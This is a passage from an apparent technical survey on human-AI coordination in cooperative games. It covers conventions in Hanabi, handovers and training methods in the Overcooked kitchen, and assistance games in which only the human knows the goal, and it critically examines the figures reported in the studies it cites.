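Suppose hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue with a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack is at 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 is playable. Of the cards the player can't see, eight match the hints and three of those are playable, so the predicted probability of failure is 5/8. If players succeed with such cards much more than three times in eight, they must be getting information from somewhere else.

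Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap averages zero if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what the game has revealed, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. An average of zero doesn't prove that all three conditions hold, because positive and negative gaps can cancel out. A positive gap doesn't prove that the players share a convention either, since a partner who prefers to point at playable cards also produces one.

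Hu and colleagues reported four levels of off-belief learning but released a fifth. Fukushima and Puphal include the fifth level, and their human data consist of 9,017 plays from 425 games on hanab.live, an online Hanabi site.

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.57 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.40 |
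| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.91 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.88 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.68 |
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.16 |

Higher levels play cards that look riskier, yet they fail less often than level 1. People take even more apparent risks, but their games average 18.52 points, compared with 24.16 for level 5. The human average counts lost games as zero, and including the points from those games would raise it only to 20.3. Level 5 therefore plays better than the average human pair while relying less on conventions, at least by this measure.

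Most of level 5's gap comes from playing a card immediately after the partner names its colour. Such cards should fail 41.1 per cent of the time but fail only 0.8 per cent of the time. People have almost the same gap in this situation, 40.9 points compared with level 5's 40.3. Fukushima and Puphal conclude that people do no better than level 2 on the conventions that both groups share. But their comparison leaves out the 11 of 21 types of situation in which the human gap was larger than every level's, so some of the similarity results from this selection.

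The largest difference is in indirect reference, where a player hints at one card to get the partner to play another. Hanab.live players call one form of this the finesse. For example, if the red stack is at 1 and a player points at the partner's red 3, the partner might conclude that their newest card is the missing red 2 and play it. In the human games, players played a card that no hint had touched 193 times right after a colour hint about a different card. Based only on the literal information in the hints, 69.6 per cent of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7 per cent did. The gap between the expected and actual failure rates is 63.9 percentage points for people and 6.1 for level 5, which rarely attempts such a play.

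Fukushima and Puphal suggest that a hierarchy built this way may be unable to express such a hint. This is plausibly because neither half of the finesse is useful without the other. An agent gains nothing by hinting at the red 3 unless its partner plays the newest card, and the partner has no reason to do that unless earlier hints of this kind have pointed to a playable newest card. If one level doesn't give such hints, the next can't learn from them. The "colour means play" convention can develop gradually because level 1 already tends to point at useful cards. People can skip the gradual stage because someone teaches them both halves of the finesse at once.

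### Blocking conventions in trained agents

A large gap in some situation doesn't show that the agents need the convention they use there. Fukushima and Puphal tested whether they need it by interfering with level 5. Whenever an agent was about to play a card in a chosen type of situation, the program blocked the play and the agent made its next-best move. For comparison, the program also blocked plays at random. All conditions used the same 1,000 decks.

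They chose the eight types of situation that contributed most to the gap. Blocking them one at a time lost little, with the eight losses adding up to 0.77 points. Blocking all eight together lost 1.84 points and reduced the gap from 21.3 to 14.3. After subtracting the estimated loss from equally frequent random blocks, the eight separate losses add up to roughly zero, while the joint loss is still 0.81 points. This last estimate extrapolates beyond the random blocks they tested.

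The agents seem to switch to other ways of conveying the same thing. When the program prevented them from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, many played it a turn later, and the score fell by 2.03 points. When it banned all plays of cards known only by colour, the score fell by 5.77 points and the gap shrank to 3.5. The agents could not retrain, so they probably lost more points than agents that could adapt would have. Fukushima and Puphal couldn't measure the value of the finesse this way because no level uses it often enough to block.

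### A common test with human proxies

For the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues collected 147,621 two- and three-player games from hanab.live and released 3,079 of them, about 2 per cent. They used the full collection to build four human proxies, which they keep on their own server. Researchers can't train agents against the proxies because they must register an experiment in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games. In an optional second part, the agent predicts people's moves in games it hasn't seen.

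Each proxy began as a clone, a network that imitates the recorded players, and then improved through self-play that kept it close to the clone, as in the driving study by Cornelisse and colleagues. The clones scored zero in 11 to 18 per cent of two-player games and in 66 to 76 per cent of three-player games. The finished proxies score zero in less than 0.4 per cent of games. This robustness came with some loss of accuracy. The two-player proxies' first choice matches the human move 63 per cent of the time, 3 and 8 percentage points less than their respective clones.

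A level-4 off-belief agent leads the paper's initial two-player leaderboard with 21.04 points. Other-play averages only 13.91, but its median is 19, so it seems to do either well or very badly. Fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a varied population of self-play partners, scores 14.01. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, scores 5.43 when its prompt describes only the current game and 9.91 when the prompt also explains the community's conventions. It has the best three-player result, 14.62, but it played only 100 games instead of 1,000, and no off-belief agent was available for three players. With access to the full collection of human data, a best response to a cloned player scores 22.59 in two-player games, so the data contain useful information that off-belief learning lacks.

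Plain imitation was the worst two-player partner, but it did better than off-belief learning at the task of predicting people's moves. An agent can evidently work well with human-like partners without playing as they do.

Dizdarević and colleagues haven't yet tested the proxies with real people. (What imitation preserves of human conventions is a question for the section on real partners.)

### Partners who know a system and partners who don't

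Other-play and off-belief learning both prevent an assistant from using "blue" to secretly mean "play your leftmost card", which almost nobody would want. It's harder to say which of the remaining strategies a person would want. Part of off-belief learning's success with the proxies may be luck, because its higher levels happen to favour colour hints for playable cards, as hanab.live players do. Other-play settles on rank hints and scores much lower.

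The human recordings also don't represent casual play, because they come from the hanab.live community, which publishes its conventions and teaches them to newcomers. Even pairs who had played only one recorded game together, and had few other recorded games, had a convention gap of 22.1 points. They could coordinate at once because both players had already learned the conventions. An agent that doesn't know the finesse may be easy for a beginner to play with, but an experienced player would have to play without a useful technique.

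Players can also do worse when they expect conventions that their partner doesn't follow. When Fukushima and Puphal paired level 5 with level 1, level 5 kept treating colour hints as invitations to play, and its failure rate on those plays rose from about 1 per cent to 13.3 per cent. Fukushima and colleagues found a similar problem in games between people and rule-based agents. When people played a card that no hint had touched, they failed 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with the 72.2 per cent predicted from the literal information. In human pairs, such plays failed only 22.3 per cent of the time, compared with a predicted 68.5 per cent. The two groups of people differ, so their skill may explain part of this contrast.

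The scores of mixed pairs give a rough idea of when conventions are worth the risk:

| Agent | With a level 1 partner | With a level 5 partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 1** | 21.09 | 19.33 |
| **Level 2** | 21.37 | 22.84 |
| **Level 5** | 19.33 | 24.16 |

If the only choices were levels 1 and 5, this would be a stag hunt. By the formula from the first section, level 5 would be the better choice once more than about 27 per cent of partners are also level 5. But level 2 scores higher than level 1 with either a level 1 or a level 5 partner, and it does better than level 5 until about 61 per cent of partners are level 5. Its advantage over level 1 with a level 1 partner is slight, but it suggests that two level 1 agents are not in equilibrium. Off-belief learning selects level 1 by restricting what agents infer, and an agent without that restriction could gain by switching to level 2.

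These thresholds are approximate because most of the scores come from a single trained agent per level. In a larger set of pairings, levels 1 and 5 averaged 18.62 when paired, instead of 19.33. With human partners, the balance would also depend on conventions such as the finesse, which all five levels lack.

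## The Overcooked kitchen where cooperation is optional

In some kitchens of the Overcooked benchmark, two cooks can each make soup alone, or one can pass ingredients to the other. They must therefore settle whether to rely on each other. Hanabi players have to rely on each other and only need to settle what a hint means. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) counted how often trained agents and their human partners passed things in such a kitchen. The agents ignored most of what people put on the counter, yet some of these teams still scored well.

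### Two kitchens

Micah Carroll and colleagues turned the video game Overcooked into a research benchmark, Overcooked-AI, in 2019. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers that use it to study zero-shot coordination. Two cooks move around a grid. On each turn, each can step in one of four directions, stay put or interact with whatever is in front of them. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for it to cook, fetch a dish, fill it and take it to the serving station. Each cook can carry one object, and each counter tile can hold one. Both cooks receive the same reward, usually 20 points per soup.

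In the Forced Coordination kitchen, a counter separates the cooks. One can reach the onions and dishes, and the other can reach the pots and the serving station. Every soup therefore takes four handovers, three for the onions and one for the dish. In Counter Circuit, a corridor runs around a central counter, with the onions on one side and the pots on the other. A cook can carry each onion around the corridor or put it on the central counter for a partner standing by the pots.

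Cooperation is required in the Forced Coordination layout and optional in Counter Circuit. Both layouts have a bad equilibrium. In Forced Coordination, both cooks do nothing because neither can make soup alone. They earn no points this way, so they lose nothing by trying something else. In Counter Circuit, the cooks ignore each other but still earn points, which they risk losing if they experiment.

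### Why learners settle on working alone

Researchers call this difficulty the shadowed equilibrium problem. As in the stag hunt, agents learn to avoid the better arrangement because their first attempts at it fail. The table below illustrates this with invented figures for soups per game.

| | Partner supplies onions | Partner cooks from the counter | Partner works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supply onions** | 0 | 4 | 2 |
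| **Cook from the counter** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Work alone** | 2 | 2 | 3 |

There are three pure equilibria. In two of them, one agent supplies and the other cooks, and in the third, both work alone. Early in training, a partner behaves almost at random. If it picks each option a third of the time, either cooperative role yields (0 + 4 + 2)/3 = 2 soups on average, while working alone yields (2 + 2 + 3)/3, or about 2.33. Both agents therefore learn to work alone. If one agent then tries a cooperative role, the total falls from 3 soups to 2, even though the pair could make 4 by cooperating.

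In a common-payoff game with two options per player, the better of two strict equilibria is always risk dominant, because a player loses more by unilaterally deviating from it. The third option matters here because cooperation has two roles, and an agent that wants to cooperate also has to guess which one its partner will take. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability $p$ and otherwise works alone. If the partner's role is known, taking the matching role yields $4p + 2(1-p)$ soups and working alone yields $2p + 3(1-p)$, so cooperating is better once $p$ exceeds one third. If the partner is equally likely to take either role, cooperating yields 2 soups on average whatever $p$ is, and working alone is never worse.

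An onion on the central counter can resolve this uncertainty, since it suggests that the partner has chosen to supply onions. An agent that understood this would need to be only slightly more than one-third sure that the supply will continue.

*Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) describes a kitchen in which three agents have to move objects along a chain. A simple hand-written passing routine works well. Two standard learning methods clearly missed this better arrangement, earning 68 and 63 per cent less than the routine.

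### Counting handovers

A score doesn't show whether two cooks worked together, so Biswas and colleagues count how often one cook's action makes a later action by the other possible. They translate each game into STRIPS, a notation from automated planning. In STRIPS, an action $a$ has preconditions, $\text{pre}(a)$, which must be true before it, and effects, $\text{add}(a)$, which become true after it. An interdependence is a pair of actions by different players $j$ and $i$ that satisfies

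$$\text{add}(a_j^{\,t}) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i^{\,t+k}).$$

Player $j$ is the giver and player $i$ the receiver. Here is how the count works for one onion:

1. Alice takes an onion from the dispenser and puts it on the central counter at step 10. The effect is "onion on counter".
2. Bob picks it up at step 14. His action has the precondition "onion on counter", so the two actions form an interdependence.
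3. Bob puts the onion in a pot, and the pair later serves the soup. The onion has contributed to the goal.
4. The program checks that the onion never returned to Alice in the same state and that Bob hadn't already held it in that state. Both conditions hold, so the interdependence is constructive.

If Bob had put the onion back and Alice had picked it up again, the exchange would have been a loop. If nobody had served the soup, the exchange would have been irrelevant to the goal. Both cases fall under "non-constructive" in the results.

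The program also records trigger actions, such as putting an onion on a counter, which create an opportunity for the partner. If the partner never uses the object, the program counts the action as a rejected offer. But it can't distinguish an offer from a case where someone puts an onion on the nearest counter just to free a hand for a dish.

The measure excludes, by design, what organisation researchers call pooled interdependence, in which people contribute separately to a shared result. Two cooks who each fill their own pot and stay out of each other's way would score zero, although many people would call that teamwork.

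### Four agents and a partner who only supplies onions

The study tested four agents that other researchers had designed for unfamiliar partners. All four trained with a population of simulated partners, which each method varies differently:

- FCP, or fictitious co-play, includes earlier versions of its partners, so some are less skilled.
- MEP rewards the population for behaving in varied ways.
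- HSP gives partners preferences of their own, such as liking or disliking certain events in the game.
- COLE concentrates on partners with whom the agent is incompatible.

In Counter Circuit, Biswas and colleagues first paired each agent with a program that only put onions on the central counter. The agent just had to put them in a pot and serve the soup. MEP averaged 43.3 points and ignored 76 per cent of the offers, while COLE averaged 36 points and ignored 89 per cent. HSP and FCP ignored every offer and served no soup.

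The zeros are surprising because HSP scored 120 and FCP 60 in this kitchen when playing with copies of themselves. An agent that merely preferred to work alone would have ignored the supplied onions and still made soup. The supplying partner may have blocked the corridor, or the agents may have stopped functioning because a counter full of onions was too unfamiliar. Unfamiliar situations also explained much of the poor cross-play that Gessler and colleagues found in Counter Circuit. The test therefore reveals a real weakness, but not necessarily a preference for the wrong equilibrium.

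Some of the figures are uncertain, but this doesn't affect the finding that the agents mostly ignored the onions. MEP's constructive interdependencies per game are listed as 0.83 in the table and 1.83 in the text. The paper estimates that full cooperation would have produced 6.59, so MEP reached either 13 or 28 per cent of that. The estimate is lower for COLE and zero for HSP and FCP, so it was probably scaled to the number of soups each team served. According to the caption, the averages cover 50 runs, but at 20 points per soup, 50 games can't produce an average score of 43.33.

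### What happened with people

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students and used 5 in a pilot and 31 in the final study, though their paper sometimes gives 36 as the number who played with the agents. Nearly two thirds of the recruits had never played Overcooked. According to the extended version, *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025), each participant played 16 rounds of 60 seconds with different agents and rated the partner after each round.

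| Agent | Counter Circuit: points | Constructive handovers | Offers ignored | Forced Coordination: points | Constructive handovers | Offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.37 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.69 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.05 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.06 | 37% |

The agents ignored 70 to 98 per cent of people's offers in Counter Circuit, where cooperation was optional, and 37 to 41 per cent in Forced Coordination, where it was required. The second range is a useful baseline because an agent by the pots in Forced Coordination can only get ingredients from the person, so most unused objects there are probably surplus or arrived too late. Even if a similar share went unused for these reasons in Counter Circuit, the agents ignored another 32 to 62 per cent of offers there.

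The participants were less critical. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 3.33 to the statement that their partner in Counter Circuit responded to their attempts to work together. That is slightly above the neutral 3, and ratings in Forced Coordination were higher. The test against 3 treats the 169 ratings as independent, although many came from the same people, so it overstates the certainty of the difference. *Who is Helping Whom?* argues that such ratings can hide a lack of cooperation, but it also acknowledges that some participants preferred to work independently. These participants may have had no reason to complain, since they made no offers for the agent to ignore.

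### Hidden failure or an equally good strategy

In the games with people, the correlation between points and constructive handovers was 0.81 in Forced Coordination and 0.19 in Counter Circuit. Biswas and colleagues conclude that reward measures cooperation reliably when cooperation is required but inadequately when it is optional.

The strong correlation follows almost directly from the kitchen's design. A soup earns 20 points and takes four handovers, so there should be one constructive handover for every five points. Dividing the four average scores in Forced Coordination by five gives 11.4, 8.8, 12.1 and 7.1, nearly the same as the measured handovers. Counting handovers adds little in this kitchen, because counting soups would give almost the same result. It's surprising that the correlation isn't even closer to 1.

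The weak correlation in Counter Circuit has two plausible explanations. Biswas and colleagues' explanation is that a person can compensate for an unresponsive agent, and the team's good score then hides the agent's inability to cooperate. But the correlation would also be weak if working alone were nearly as good as passing onions, because ignoring an onion would then barely lower the score.

Results without people give the second reading some support. In self-play, COLE and HSP both scored 120 in Counter Circuit, although COLE made 10.2 constructive handovers per game and HSP only 1.8. With human proxies, HSP had the highest score, 160, with 4.5 handovers, while COLE made the most handovers, 7.5, but scored only 100. The paper's text gives MEP's 140 as the highest score, but its table lists HSP's 160. Scores with these proxies were also well above the 23 to 76 points the agents earned with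 people.

A correlation can't show how well full cooperation would work when almost no teams cooperate fully. If one cook supplied every onion, there would be three handovers per soup. When paired with people, COLE's teams had about one handover for every two soups, and MEP's teams had fewer. These data therefore compare teams that hardly passed anything with teams that passed slightly more. Biswas and colleagues describe passing as more efficient, and it saves a walk around the counter, but they don't report the score of a pair that passes consistently. Running two copies of a scripted passing routine, one in each role, would provide that score.

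A low handover count also doesn't show whether the agent was productive or idle. If a team serves four soups without passing anything, each cook may have made two, or the person may have made all four. To tell which happened, researchers would need to record who did the work for each soup.

The evidence for hidden failure therefore comes mainly from the scripted partner and the ignored offers, and much less from the correlation of 0.19. People who prefer to work alone may get on well with these agents in Counter Circuit, but those who start passing onions are likely to waste effort, whichever strategy is better for the team.

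### Rewarding cooperation directly

Biswas and colleagues also tried to move agents away from working alone by adding a reward for constructive interdependence:

$$r_{\text{modified}} = r_{\text{task}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{teaming}}.$$

FCP, MEP and HSP were trained for 5 million steps with and without the extra reward. Constructive interdependence rose steadily with the extra reward but barely changed without it. The task reward was similar in both cases.

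If each constructive handover counts as one point, passing all three onions adds 0.9 points to a soup worth 20. In the invented game above, such a small bonus wouldn't make cooperation the better choice with a randomly acting partner, because working alone is ahead by a third of a soup, or almost 7 points. The bonus was enough in Counter Circuit, which suggests that passing and working alone are close in value there. The stable task reward also supports this, because agents that had escaped a much worse equilibrium should have served more soup.

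The researchers call these experiments preliminary and show only training curves. They didn't test whether the agents accept more onions from people or keep passing them once the bonus is gone.

Handover rewards can also backfire. When Sheng and Paleja gave agents a bonus whenever one put an object down and another soon picked it up, results varied widely between runs. Some agents kept exchanging the same items without making progress on the soup, while others mostly ignored the bonus. The measure used by Biswas and colleagues offers some protection because it excludes loops and objects that never reach a served soup.

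Sheng and Paleja's own method, influence-based team steering, rewards actions that make a useful response from a teammate more likely. It doesn't specify what the response has to be. Training has three stages:

1. The program trains five teams in self-play. Besides the task reward, agents get a bonus for influencing teammates and a small one for behaving unlike the other teams.
2. A network learns to tell from the last 20 steps of play which of the five teams the current team most resembles.
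3. A new agent trains with members of these teams and gets a bonus when play starts to resemble a higher-scoring team.

To calculate the influence bonus, the program first identifies the action that would change the positions and objects in the kitchen most. It then compares two predictions of whether a teammate will take that action within four steps:

$$r_i^{\text{inf}} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max\big(q_{i\to j} - \omega_j,\, 0\big).$$

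Here $n$ is the number of agents, $\omega_j$ is the predicted probability that teammate $j$ will respond, based on the situation alone, and $q_{i\to j}$ is the same probability when agent $i$'s action is also taken into account. If putting an onion on the counter raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the agent's reward for influencing that teammate is 0.3 before weighting. The four-step window matters because a teammate may have to walk to the counter before responding. In the three-agent chain kitchen, average scores were 31.7 per cent higher with this window than with a one-step window. They fell by 32.1 per cent when the window grew to seven steps, probably because many of the later actions had other causes.

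The steering bonus in the third stage depends on the quality of current play,

$$Q = \sum_m p(m)\,S(m),$$

where $p(m)$ is the predicted resemblance to team $m$ and $S(m)$ is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the pool contained only two teams, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4. If play moved from an even resemblance to 80 per cent resemblance to the better team, $Q$ would rise from 0.65 to 0.80. The agent receives half of any increase over the next ten steps, here 0.075. This comes close to rewarding equilibrium selection itself, but the agent can only be steered towards patterns that at least one of the five teams has discovered.

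In the human study, ten people each played with one agent, and ten pairs of people played with one agent as a third teammate. Everyone tried three kinds of kitchen with agents trained by three methods.

| Kitchen | Influence-based steering | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, one person and one agent | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| Forced Coordination, two people and one agent | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

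GAMMA trains an agent with partners drawn from a generative model of behaviour. The table includes only the 4 of 12 planned comparisons that were statistically significant. Sheng and Paleja chose kitchens where high scores depend on coordination, and Counter Circuit wasn't among them. Their results suggest that the method helps when progress depends on a long chain of actions, but don't suggest that it makes agents accept optional help. Even with influence rewards, the learned agents performed worse than the hand-written routine in the three-agent chain kitchen.

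### Training with partners who avoid certain places

Other researchers leave the agent's own reward alone and change its training partners. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, penalise partners for coming close to selected situations. A partner that has to avoid one corridor, for example, learns another route. The penalised reward is

$$\tilde r = r - \alpha \sum_{\tilde s} \frac{1}{\lVert s' - \tilde s\rVert + \epsilon},$$

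where $s'$ is the new situation, each $\tilde s$ is a blocked one, $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The partners know what is blocked. The main agent doesn't, and it receives the ordinary reward. It trains half the time with copies of itself and half the time with these partners.

Blocking the only place to collect dishes would produce a useless partner. The program therefore estimates how much blocking each situation would reduce expected reward, written $\Delta V$, and chooses which to block with probability proportional to $\exp(-\beta\,\Delta V)$. During training, $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1. If blocking a corridor tile reduces expected reward by 1 point and blocking the dishes reduces it by 4, the program is equally likely to choose either at first. By the end, it is $e^3$, or about 20, times more likely to choose the corridor tile.

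Kang and colleagues first used a task with a clear selection problem. Four agents start in the middle of a grid and must cover four goals, which they can divide among themselves in 4! = 24 ways. Agents trained by plain self-play scored 990 with their training partners and 77 with agents from other runs. FCP raised this cross-play score to 236, and state blocking raised it to 957.

The improvement in Counter Circuit was smaller but still large:

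| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 158 | 32 |
| MEP | 87 | 83 |
| FCP | 103 | 107 |
| State blocking | 246 | 168 |

The new method's cross-play score fell to 38 without the blocked partners and was 119 with randomly selected blocks. Kang and colleagues tuned the penalty separately for each kitchen, which may account for part of the lead. In Counter Circuit, agents trained with state blocking still scored 78 points lower with unfamiliar partners than in self-play, a loss of almost a third.

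In tests with 40 people, agents trained with state blocking had the highest average score in all five standard kitchens, the fewest collisions per soup, and the highest ratings for smooth coordination. The drop in collisions fits the method, since Kang and colleagues explain that the blocks mainly change the partners' routes. They don't report how often the agents used objects that people had put on the counter, and an agent could become very good at letting people pass in the corridor without using those objects.

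### Varying the kitchen as well as the partner

Zhang and colleagues' method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), varies both the partners and the kitchens. They train six partners in self-play across thousands of randomly generated kitchens and add earlier versions of each partner to represent different levels of skill. A new agent then trains with this group in similarly varied kitchens. It must also predict the state of the kitchen after each move. That state depends partly on the partner's actions, so the agent has to learn something about its partner to predict well.

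In a simple foraging task used to test the effect of partner variety, two agents are rewarded only if they go to the same one of two goals and stay there. An earlier method that varies the environment but trains in self-play handled new goal locations well. When the partners were also new, it scored only about half as much as CECP. Varying the environment thus didn't stop agents from forming their own conventions about which goal to choose.

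Zhang and colleagues kept the five standard Overcooked kitchens out of CECP's training. In two of them, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, 73 people played 200-step games with CECP and five other agents. CECP earned significantly more on average than every other agent. Participants also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating, and felt it got in their way less.

This success probably comes more from the variety of kitchens and the prediction task than from the variety of partners. Cross-play scores fell when Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task. They also measured how much the partners' choices differed in the same situations, on a scale where zero means identical behaviour. The average over the five kitchens was 0.299 for CECP's partners and 0.309 for FCP's. In Counter Circuit, CECP's partners were slightly less varied than those of FCP, MEP and a fourth method.

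CECP adapts most clearly to its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent holds an onion and can use either of two pots. It tends to choose the closer pot with a well-trained partner, because it expects the partner to add another onion there, but with a poorly trained partner it tends to choose the other pot, where its onion completes a soup. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's internal representation captures a partner's general skill better than the partner's specific intentions. They didn't measure handovers, so it is unknown whether the agent recognises an onion on the counter as an offer.

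State blocking and CECP both prepare an agent for several ways of working, but neither gives it a reason to prefer the best one when its partner would accept any of them. In principle, an agent trained this way could follow a supplier's lead but still work alone when paired with someone willing to cooperate.

### Choosing one of three recipes

Counter Circuit makes selection hard to study because the boundary between working together and working alone is vague. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) uses a kitchen with a clearer choice. Two players can make a salad from potato and broccoli, lettuce and onion, or tomato and carrot. Each must add one ingredient from their own side, so they have to choose the same recipe without discussing it. Each recipe is a separate equilibrium. The pair plays several consecutive episodes, so both players can adjust after a mismatch.

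Adjusting to a partner can itself cause a mismatch. Suppose a person starts with lettuce and the agent with tomato. If both switch to the ingredient their partner just used, they mismatch again with the ingredients swapped. If each switches independently with probability $s$, they match in the next episode only if exactly one of them switches, which has probability $2s(1-s)$ and is never more than one half. If one player keeps their first choice and the other switches, they match in the next episode.

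An agent trained only with fixed partners never has to deal with this, because its partners don't respond to what it does. NestRL introduces responsive partners in steps:

1. Level 0 consists of hand-designed policies that don't take the partner into account.
2. Each level 1 agent trains with some of these policies and learns to adapt to them.
3. The level 2 agent trains with several level 1 agents, whose strategies no longer change. It doesn't know which one it has been paired with, and each adapts to what it does during play.

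NestRL's levels resemble those of off-belief learning, but they concern how partners adapt to each other, not how they interpret past moves. NestRL stops at level 2 because its designers consider this kind of limited reasoning a realistic model of people, though they acknowledge that people can also adapt in other ways. Level 2 agents learned both to wait for a partner and to take the initiative, the two roles that resolve a mismatch.

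According to a theorem in the paper, agents trained this way won't develop arbitrary signals, such as a movement that means "lettuce" only to agents that trained together. The proof relies on three strong assumptions: the level 0 policies contain no such signals, each new agent learns an optimal strategy, and some single strategy works perfectly with every partner in the level below. The paper defines an arbitrary signalling convention as one incompatible with every other solution, so an agent that works with several different partners can't be following one. The theorem explains why varied, unchanging partners discourage these signals, but it doesn't determine which recipe a pair will choose.

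In a study with 25 people, NestRL agents had a higher success rate than agents trained by existing methods. They adapted within a series of episodes, and participants found them more responsive. Because the recipes are equally good, success means agreeing on any one of them. A version where one salad was worth more, or where each player could make a less valuable salad alone, would also test whether the agent can lead a person out of a worse equilibrium.

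## Assistance games in which only the human knows the goal

In NestRL's kitchen, a pair could succeed with any salad as long as both players chose the same one. In an assistance game, the person wants one particular dish, and the assistant has to infer which one from the person's actions. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Fern and colleagues (2014), who described "hidden-goal" problems, and to *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016), which defined a two-player game with identical payoffs.

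The game starts with a random draw of a goal $\theta$, which only the human sees. The human and the assistant then act in a shared environment, and both receive the reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state $s$, their two actions and the goal. Together they try to maximise

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The human's strategy $\pi_H$ can depend on the goal. The assistant's strategy $\pi_R$ can depend only on the states and actions so far.

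### Two bowls and two dishes

Giving the person and the assistant identical payoffs rules out conflict, but it doesn't determine what an action means. Suppose a person wants soup or salad with equal probability and can put out a red bowl or a blue one. The assistant sees the bowl and serves a dish. Both earn 1 if it is the right dish and 0 otherwise, whatever the bowl's colour. The table shows the average payoff for the main strategies.

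| | Red means soup | Red means salad | Always serve soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red for soup, blue for salad** | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Blue for soup, red for salad** | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Always red** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two opposite codes are both equilibria with a payoff of 1. The bottom-right cell is also an equilibrium, because the person gains nothing by signalling to an assistant that ignores the bowls, and the assistant gains nothing by watching for a signal the person never sends. As in Say-Select, the reward gives players no reason to prefer one code over the other, and players who each pick one at random average 0.5, no more than they would get without communicating.

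The uninformative equilibrium is fragile here because if the person becomes even slightly more likely to use red for soup, the assistant does better by paying attention to the bowl's colour. The equilibrium is much more robust when one goal is common. If the person wants soup 90 per cent of the time, an assistant that sees a blue bowl should still serve soup unless blue is more than nine times as likely when the person wants salad as when they want soup.

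The equilibria can also differ in value, and a pair that communicates perfectly can do worse than one that doesn't communicate at all. If the person still wants soup 90 per cent of the time, the right dish is worth 0.8, and using the closer red bowl is worth another 0.2, then using red for soup and blue for salad earns 0.98 on average. If the person always uses red and the assistant always serves soup, they earn 0.92. Using blue for soup and red for salad earns only 0.82, because the person fetches the distant bowl nine times out of ten. A person who expects the assistant to follow that code still does best by following it too, since using red when they want soup would earn 0.2 instead of 0.8.

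### Teaching through useful work

A person who fetches the blue bowl gives up 0.2 in immediate reward to give the assistant more information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that this can be optimal, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) summarises their result. In a teaching equilibrium, the human chooses actions partly for what they reveal, and the assistant interprets them on that assumption.

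*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a cooking task in which only the person knows the recipe. The person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomato) but can't directly tell the robot which one. At each step, the person and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. They earn a reward of 1 for the right recipe and 0 otherwise.

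Suppose they have only two steps, and the robot starts with meat because both recipes need it. The person can signal soup by adding tomato first, or a sandwich by adding bread. After tomato, one of them adds bread and the other tomato. After bread, the robot adds the second slice and the person does nothing. But a different code works equally well. The person signals soup by adding bread first, or a sandwich by doing nothing in the first step. After bread, both add tomato, and after the pause, both add bread. Adding bread first therefore means "sandwich" in one equilibrium and "soup" in the other. If a person who wants a sandwich follows the first code and the robot follows the second, the robot adds tomato and ruins the meal.

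Computing such strategies is difficult because the human's plan must specify an action for every possible goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' approach treats the pair as a single planner that can't observe the goal. At each step, the planner chooses the robot's action and a rule that assigns the human an action for each goal. With four actions per player, there are $4^2 \times 4 = 64$ combinations for two recipes and more than four million for ten.

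Malik and colleagues reduce this to the robot's four actions. Their method works backwards from the end of the task, so at each step it has already computed how the robot would respond to each human action. Because the human knows the goal, it can calculate the human's best action for each recipe directly, without searching through the rules. The method also works if the human makes mistakes, as long as the probability of each action depends on its expected value. A common model sets this probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, where $Q$ is the action's expected value and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes.

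They report that exact solutions became several orders of magnitude faster to compute. In the solutions to larger tasks, the human chose actions that were worse in themselves but told the robot more about the goal, so the robot learned it faster. However, each solution sets both players' strategies together. If several codes are equally good, as in the two-step kitchen, the program can return any of them, and a person who hasn't seen the solution may follow a different one.

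### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

Even when the code isn't arbitrary, a robot can misjudge how much a person is trying to tell it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a literal human, who simply pursues the goal, from a pedagogic human, who tries to teach the robot the goal. A robot is literal or pedagogic depending on which kind of human it assumes it is helping.

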